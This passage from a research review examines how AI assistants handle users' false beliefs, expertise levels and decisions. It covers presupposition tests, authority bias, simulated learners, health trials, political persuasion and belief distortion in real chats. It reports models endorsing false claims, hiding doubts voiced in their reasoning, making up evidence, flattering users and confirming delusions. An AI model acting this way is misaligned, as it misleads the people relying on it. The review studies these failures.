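| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (September 2024) | 22.1% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 18.3% |

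A smaller test covered nine models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers told each model either to support the user's autonomy or to answer directly and skip unnecessary caveats. The choice changed scores for correcting mistakes by only 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 30 points for scores on leaving important decisions to the user. Neither instruction mentioned correcting mistakes, so one that did might have had more effect.

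People's messages to an assistant usually include a question or request, and the mistake is often a *false presupposition*, a false belief that the question or request relies on but doesn't state. One example is the tenant asking where to find a cheap boiler engineer.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into messages at five levels of insistence. At the lowest level, the person simply asks about the claim; in the middle, they take it for granted; and at the highest, they demand an article that supports it with evidence. The researchers tested GPT-OSS 20B, two sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

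With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS) of the false claims. At the highest level of insistence, the range was 37% to 70%. Someone who demands a one-sided article may know it's one-sided, so these last figures probably overstate how often models mislead people who are sincerely mistaken.

But some of the replies were clearly misleading. The researchers read 240 replies in which a model had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning, which a person who reads only the final answer may never see. In 43%, it had left out contrary facts or misrepresented the evidence, and in about 12% it had made evidence up.

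A model may also miss a mistake because it doesn't know the facts. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, separated this problem from going along with a mistake despite knowing the facts. They asked models about German parties' policies both directly and through loaded questions. One loaded question asked whether voters resented a far-right party's opposition to permanent border controls, although the party supports them. Llama 3 8B replied that many voters were angry about it. They concluded that models have significant difficulty rejecting false beliefs. Giving a model more facts won't help if it already knows the truth and still goes along with the mistake.

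Asking a model to check the question first may not be enough either. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which contained a false presupposition. When asked outright whether the questions were sound, the model gave the sound ones an average score of 0.93 and the others 0.84. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and a stronger one might tell them apart better.

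### When a document backs up the mistake

The tenant's false belief comes from a signed lease, and models can be easier to mislead with a document than with a person's opinion. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a note saying that a verified source had endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the initially correct answers. It had little effect on the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In most models, a user who claimed to be an expert had less effect than the note.

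The researchers then altered the internal signals of several open models. When they removed the signal linked to sources from Qwen3.5, its agreement with wrong sources fell by 70 percentage points and its agreement with wrong users fell by 17. Removing the signal linked to users reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. Training a model not to give in to wrong users may therefore leave it too likely to agree with wrong sources.

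Trusting a verified source is often sensible, and a model that never did so couldn't learn anything from a search. But a lease is poor evidence of what the law says, even though it reliably shows what the landlord wrote. An assistant that treats the lease as an authority on the law will repeat the invalid clause to the tenant.

### Corrections nobody needed

Developers can make a model look for false presuppositions before it answers, but it may then find them where there are none. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested such methods on several models. The methods that caught the most false presuppositions tended to worsen answers to ordinary questions the most.

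The researchers traced the problem to fact-checking. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of false presuppositions in simple factual questions, but also 24% of true ones. For questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones and 69% of the true ones. A model that rejects nearly every presupposition will score well on any test made up mostly of false ones.

In ordinary use, most questions are sound. The researchers read 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot and found false presuppositions in about 13%. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions, 130 of them with a false presupposition, and checks one presupposition in each:

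| Subject | Mistaken people corrected (of 130) | Other people corrected needlessly (of 870) | Share of corrections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 122 | 206 | 37% |
| Cancer | 125 | 600 | 17% |

If half the questions had contained a false presupposition, 80% of the corrections about simple facts would have been right. So a checker can do well in a test even if most of its corrections are wrong in use. Wrong corrections are more likely when a question has several presuppositions. If a question has three true presuppositions and the checker's errors are independent, the checker has a 56% chance of rejecting at least one.

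Wang and colleagues scored each method's replies from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores by how common each kind of question is:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on questions with a false presupposition) + 0.87 × (score on other questions).

A method that gains a full point on mistaken questions has no overall advantage if it drops 0.15 points on the others. By this measure, simply answering the question was the best method.

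The formula treats a missed mistake and a needless correction as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose correcting a mistake is worth 10 points to the person, and a needless correction wastes 1 point's worth of reading time. For the simple facts, checking would then have a net benefit of 1,220 − 206 = 1,014 points. But if each needless correction talked somebody out of a true belief, and that did 10 points of harm, the total would be 1,220 − 2,060 = −840. An assistant can limit this harm by giving a reason the person can check.

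The 13% comes from a sample of 100, so the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 21%. Wang and colleagues expect the share to be higher in medicine and law, where people know less.

More reasoning doesn't always help. When Gemini 3 Flash checked the cancer questions without outside sources, reasoning first lowered the share of true presuppositions it accepted from 33% to 22%. In the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, reasoning made the smaller Qwen model better at rejecting false claims but worse at confirming true ones, while it made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at both.

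### Answers for experts and beginners

Assistants already change their answers according to who seems to be asking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same four questions about quitting smoking, posing each time as one of twelve people. They counted how many of seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement or withdrawal symptoms, each reply contained. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer kinds of fact than novices. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 2.7 for experts and 4.2 for novices. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more.

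Leaving out facts can suit the user. One of the experts was a lung doctor, who would gain nothing from hearing that nicotine patches exist. But another was a 16-year-old who volunteered at a clinic and claimed to know the research well, and who might have missed something. In the shopping study by Kostric and colleagues, people's ratings of their own knowledge were a poor guide to what they knew, so an assistant that relies on such ratings will sometimes leave out a fact the person needs.

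Yousefi and colleagues instructed the models to give everyone the same core facts while adapting the tone and wording. This narrowed the differences between people in all six models, but the total number of facts rose in some and fell in others. However, people shouldn't always get the same facts. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its replies to teenagers and 88% of those to middle-aged people, and American regulators haven't approved these medicines for teenagers who want to stop smoking.

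People seem to like answers that match their level of expertise. In *ExPerT* (2026), participants at every self-described level were more satisfied with such answers than with ordinary ones, though they didn't necessarily learn more from them.

### A simulated user who learns

*Information calibration* means fitting the amount, depth and order of information to what a person knows and can absorb. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a simulated user whose knowledge changes during a conversation.

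For each question, a language model breaks a full answer into 10 to 30 ideas and records which ones a person must understand before others. In a probability problem about coloured lamps, for example, the person needs to know how to count combinations before they can count the ways to arrange the lamps. For each idea, the simulated user is unaware of it, struggles with it, partly understands it or knows it well. A novice starts unaware of half the ideas and knows 10% of them well. An advanced user starts with 80% known well and has heard of all of them.

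A language model writes the simulated user's messages and doesn't mention ideas the user is unaware of. After each reply from the assistant, the program updates the user's knowledge. A good explanation raises the user's understanding of an idea by one level, but a bare mention can only raise it from unaware to struggling. The user can't get past struggling with an idea until they at least partly understand everything it depends on, and they never forget what they have learned.

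Too many ideas at once slow learning down. Each idea the assistant mentions adds to the load: 1.75 if the user is unaware of it, 1 if they are struggling, 0.7 if they partly understand it and 0.35 if they know it well. Ideas that the user tries to work through themselves add more. The user's capacity τ (tau) is 55% of the number of ideas in the graph. When the load L exceeds it, each idea moves up by only

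1 / (1 + ((L − τ)/τ)²)

of a level, and this partial progress carries over to later replies.

With 20 ideas, the capacity is 11. If a reply explains all ten ideas that a novice has never heard of, the load is 17.5, so each idea moves up 0.74 of a level. If it explained only six of them, the load would be 10.5 and each would move up a full level. For someone who already partly understood all ten, the load would be only 7.

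The penalty is mild enough that an assistant can overload the simulated user and still teach them more than a careful assistant does. Ten ideas at 0.74 of a level each add up to more progress than six at a full level each, and by this formula the novice makes the most progress from a reply that explains nine.

The program calculates three measures from each conversation:

- *Knowledge gain* is the total number of levels the user moves up across all the ideas.
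- *Delivery calibration* combines the share of explained ideas that the user takes in with the share of ideas they were ready for that they take in. If an assistant explains five ideas and the user takes in two, out of eight they were ready for, the shares are 40% and 25%, and their harmonic mean is 0.31.
- *Cognitive overload* is the average load as a share of capacity, counting any load above capacity as 1.

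### Does the simulation match real people?

To check the simulator, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations in which people used an AI assistant to understand a mathematics problem or a question from a professional field. They compared pairs of assistants, leaving out pairs for which people's results hardly differed. The simulator picked the assistant with which people did better in 27 of 37 comparisons in mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 on professional questions (74%), compared with 50% for guessing. It was right all 13 times for novices in mathematics, but no better than chance for people at the intermediate level.

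A simpler simulated user, whose knowledge never changed, correctly predicted which assistant people would rate higher overall in 16 of 22 comparisons, while KnowSim did so in 17. The simpler one can't produce the three measures, but this result gives little evidence that tracking knowledge improves predictions of what people will like.

Lee and colleagues compared three styles of answer in some of the conversations. An *adaptive* assistant judged the person's level from each message and gave novices one new idea at a time. A *comprehensive* one wrote up to ten sentences that also covered related ideas. A *Socratic* one mostly asked questions. The simulator predicted the direction of 13 of 17 differences between styles in mathematics and 16 of 20 on professional questions. Lee and colleagues don't report how much people learned with each style, so a designer can't use the comparison to choose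 one.

They then ran nine models through the simulator with reasoning switched off. The table shows four, and the other five were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen 3.6 35B and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Model | Levels gained by novices | Overload for novices | Levels gained by advanced users | Overload for advanced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.945 | 0.5 | 0.890 |
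| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 0.940 | 0.4 | 0.903 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.882 | 0.6 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.873 |

DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro taught advanced users the most and overloaded novices least. Lee and colleagues conclude that the best model depends on the user's level. But for advanced users, the nine models differed by at most 0.4 of a level, because these users had little left to learn. There is better evidence that novices face a trade-off between learning more and being overloaded.

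Most of the models' explanations taught users nothing. Of the ideas explained to novices, 65% had no effect because the novice lacked a prerequisite or was overloaded. Advanced users were already familiar with 89% of the ideas explained to them. This is not much worse than chance, since an assistant that picked ideas at random would have repeated something familiar at least 80% of the time.

Like a mastery score, KnowSim has no level for a firm false belief. A simulated tenant who is wrongly sure that the lease is binding would move up a level after one good explanation, but real people may reject the explanation, as most participants did when the robot Pepper corrected them. A model could therefore do well in KnowSim and still be bad at correcting mistakes.

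### Does training on approval cause these failures?

Many developers train assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Critics suspect that people prefer replies that agree with them and look complete, and that assistants therefore learn to agree and to say too much.

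There is stronger evidence that AI assistants agree with users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of Anthropic's training data, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

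Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can magnify such a preference. In their model, training multiplies each reply's probability by e raised to the power of its score times the training strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its replies, and agreeing replies score one point more than corrections. At a strength of 1, the share that agree rises to 54%, and at 2 it rises to 76%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, a strength of 1 would raise this to 2.7%. Agreement with false beliefs should therefore grow most where the model already gave a mix of agreeing and correcting replies. The same training would reduce agreement if corrections scored higher, but in their experiments agreeing replies often scored higher.

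Lee and colleagues argue that this kind of training rewards full answers in a single message and does little to reward spreading information over a conversation. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't compare models trained in different ways. But they did find that people who rated their mathematics conversations more highly tended to learn slightly less (correlation −0.27). Among novices, those who felt that the explanations suited their level also tended to learn less. Perhaps learning feels like hard work, or people enjoy a clear explanation without being able to use it afterwards. A developer who relied on such ratings could end up rewarding conversations that teach people less.

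Training on approval can't fully explain why models fail to correct mistakes, because some models got much better at correcting them while developers were still using human feedback. Missing knowledge and models' trust in documents also contribute.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the training score of replies that agree with the user, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. To apply the penalty only to those beliefs, a developer has to know which ones are false. If a weak fact-checker marks true beliefs as false, the penalty would teach the model to correct people who were right.

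## Do people gain control when they get information from AI?

An assistant can give the tenant an accurate answer at the right level and the flat can still stay cold, because the tenant has to describe the problem, pick out the useful part of the reply and act on it. Researchers therefore have to measure what people decide or do to find out whether AI gives them more effective control. Much of this work concerns health.

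### Medical advice that gets lost on the way

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could ask a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the others used whatever source they liked.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and named a relevant condition more often, 47% of the time.

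In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the person's opening message left out part of what the model needed. GPT-4o named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on its own, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were right, and people without medical training had to guess which to believe. As a result, people who used GPT-4o named a relevant condition in less than 35% of their answers. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

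A helper can get some of the missing details by asking for them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres and colleagues, 2025) describes four Google studies with 163 people who asked about their own health. People often didn't know which details mattered. In a randomised comparison, they rated an assistant that asked for such details as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. But the ratings don't show whether people made better decisions.

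### When people get a ready-made answer

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a real patient's description of symptoms and asked whether the patient should seek emergency care, see a doctor or treat the problem at home. Instead of typing questions into a tool themselves, participants then read advice that the researchers had already obtained from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks about symptoms, and answered again.

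| Source of advice | Right before the advice | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada was right in 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so people who read its advice closed about two-thirds of the gap between their own accuracy and the app's. Missing details can't explain the ChatGPT result, because the researchers had pasted in the whole description. In separate interviews with 24 people, some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information, and contradictory recommendations made them treat a case as more urgent. The trial took about four minutes and used the March 2024 version of ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about long conversations with a current model.

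Newer systems can still give poor or confusing advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. It also describes an answer from ChatGPT-5.5 that mixed self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Each part may be sensible, but someone with chest pain needs to know which part to act on first.

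People with some training can gain much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. They probably knew which symptoms to mention and could judge the suggestions. But training doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small trial in which teams handled simulated emergencies. Access to a model made them neither faster nor more accurate, and in 3 of 18 scenarios every team that used it chose a wrong answer. Teams often stopped talking to each other to read the model's answers.

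The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that doctors can also adopt a model's mistakes. The doctors answered each of 16 questions alone, then again after seeing a model's answer. No group got guidelines or a search tool instead of the model's answer, so some of the improvement in accuracy might have come from having any reference material or from thinking about the question twice.

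Even when people act on advice, they may not benefit. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to the title of the experiment's report, the advice did not improve their wellbeing. *Tailored to you* also cites evidence that people are less likely to follow an AI's moral advice when the AI justifies it badly, so they don't accept everything they are told.

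### Facts that persuade

Changing someone's mind is easier to measure than improving their decisions, but a change of mind doesn't show that they were well informed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and measured persuasion as the difference in agreement, on a 0–100 scale, between people who had these conversations and people who hadn't.

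They also gave the models different instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to people's moral values or offering plenty of facts and evidence. Asking for facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later.

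The facts became less reliable as the models offered more of them. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got the instruction to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| Conversation | Change in opinion | Checkable claims | Inaccurate claims |
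|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the experiments | 9.4 points | 5.6 | 16.0% |
| Most persuasive combination | 15.9 points | 22.1 | 29.7% |

By these figures, someone in the most persuasive conversation would hear about three times as many accurate claims as usual, but seven times as many inaccurate ones. If the conversation lasted nine minutes, the average, they would hear a new claim every 25 seconds, too fast to check each one.

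The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade people any better. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims also didn't increase persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. An honest assistant might therefore persuade people about as well by giving them many accurate facts.

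But accurate information can also mislead people if it all supports one side. Suppose one chatbot argues for a cap on rents and another argues against it, and each moves its listeners ten points toward its side. The chatbots would look equally successful, but the two groups can't both have moved closer to the opinion they would hold if they knew all the relevant facts. The experiments on conspiracy theories avoided much of this problem because the researchers chose beliefs that were almost certainly false, so a fall in belief was probably an improvement.

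Researchers could test what people know before and after the conversation to see whether it informed them. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) does this for political knowledge and also measures people's confidence in their own understanding. If their confidence rises but their knowledge doesn't, people may stop looking for facts they still need. Researchers could also show people the best arguments against their new opinion and check whether they still hold it.

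### Distorted beliefs in ordinary conversations

Outside experiments, nobody assigns the AI a position to argue for, but it can still strengthen a person's false belief by agreeing with it. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to sort the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

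They rate a conversation's potential to distort someone's beliefs as severe if the AI confirms delusions or gives made-up information, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and mild if it fails to correct a small factual error. Most of the missed corrections in the tests of AI assistants would therefore not count as severe.

In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, there was severe potential for people to adopt a false belief. In 0.048%, people seemed to have adopted one. For example, they said that the AI had opened their eyes, or they acted on the belief. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The AI rarely invented the false belief and more often agreed enthusiastically with what the person already suspected, especially about what other people were thinking.

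Rates this low are hard to measure, because even a small share of harmless conversations labelled wrongly can outnumber the real cases. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the method wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be errors. A first model filtered out most conversations and left about 110,000 for a second model to rate, so the second model would produce that many errors by mislabelling only 0.7% of them.

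The researchers compared the second model's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones. Across all the scales, the ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are far too few to detect an error rate of 0.7%. The researchers argue that a model prone to false alarms about people adopting false beliefs would have produced many obvious ones while they were developing the method. However, they checked only a handful of real examples of these cases.

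The method also missed cases. The first filter removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm the researchers studied. People may also act on a false belief without returning to tell the AI. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. We can't tell from this evidence whether missed cases outnumber false alarms.

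People's approval is a poor guide to these harms. In a separate set of conversations that people had chosen to rate, the share of positive ratings was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and for those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. People gave lower ratings when they had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. Unlike someone who regrets a message, someone with a new false belief usually doesn't know that something went wrong.

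The analysis leaves out how often people learned something true and useful, so even perfectly accurate rates of harm could not show whether Claude gives people more or less control overall.

### Assistants that speak without being asked

Some assistants offer help unprompted, so they could help people who don't know what to ask. Researchers have built them mainly for programmers. In a controlled study in *Need Help?* (2024), programmers were more productive with an assistant that offered suggestions in a chat window. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 programmers worked more efficiently with an assistant that offered help unprompted than with one that waited for instructions, but the unprompted help disrupted their work. Showing where the AI was working and what it was doing reduced the disruption.

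ProMemAssist, an experimental assistant for smart glasses, tries to speak when the wearer has room in their working memory. It uses a camera and microphones to estimate up to seven things they have in mind, then scores each possible message as

0.6 × importance + 0.4 × relevance − cost of pushing something out of memory − cost of clashing with what is already there.

The assistant speaks at once if the score is above 0.75, waits if the score is between 0 and 0.75, and otherwise drops the message. Suppose someone is packing for a trip and the assistant could remind them about their medicine. The reminder has an importance of 0.9 and a relevance of 1, which together give 0.94. If the two costs are 0.1 and 0.05, the score is 0.79 and the assistant speaks. If the person is trying to remember what a friend has just said, the costs might be 0.3 and 0.2, so the score is 0.44 and the assistant waits.

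Twelve engineers and scientists used ProMemAssist while packing, setting a table or tidying. They also used a version that didn't estimate their working memory. In that version, a language model decided when to speak and was instructed to avoid unhelpful interruptions.

| | ProMemAssist | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 130 | 332 |
| Messages that people welcomed or acted on | 32 (25%) | 31 (9%) |
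| Average time per task | 175 seconds | 182 seconds |
| Frustration, from 1 to 7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

People got about the same number of useful messages from both versions, but they ignored about 200 fewer messages from ProMemAssist. The difference in task time could easily be due to chance. Of the ten ratings, only frustration showed a statistically significant difference (p = 0.043). If the versions were equally good and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would still be about 40%. The tasks had no fixed list of facts that people needed, so the researchers couldn't count useful messages that ProMemAssist failed to give.

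Even with good timing, some people didn't feel in control. Five people felt free to ignore the assistant, but five others disliked that they couldn't tell it how often to speak or what to speak about. One said that a single misleading suggestion could stop them from trusting it.

Choosing the moment is also hard for newer models. *MemoProAgent* (2026) tests whether a model that watches video from a person's point of view can give them a reminder based on their past. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the relevant memory at the right moment. It succeeded 38% of the time when it had to choose the moment itself, and 15% when it had to find the memory. No people received these reminders, so the test can't show whether they would find reminders with a 38% success rate useful or just annoying.

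### Success at one task or control over many?

None of these studies measures effective control over a range of goals. The health trials test decisions about prepared cases, the political experiments measure agreement with one position, and the programming studies measure progress on tasks the researchers chose. An assistant can do well on such tests by telling people exactly what to do, even if they learn nothing they could use for another purpose.

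Suppose a tenant might want a repair, a refund or a way out of the lease. One chatbot writes the letter for the repair and says nothing else, while another explains all three options more briefly. These are their invented success rates:

| | Repair | Refund | Leaving the lease | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the repair letter | 90% | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| Explains all three options | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

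The first chatbot would do better in a trial that tested only repairs, but the second scores higher on Heitzig and Potham's measure, with 0.11 bits of power compared with −0.27 for the first (ζ = 2).

Researchers could test whether people gain control by letting them talk to the assistant about a situation, then randomly assigning each person one of several goals. People who had only received instructions for the most obvious goal would often fail. A comparison group using an ordinary search engine would show how much of any gain came from the AI. A second test some weeks later would show how much people still knew without the assistant.
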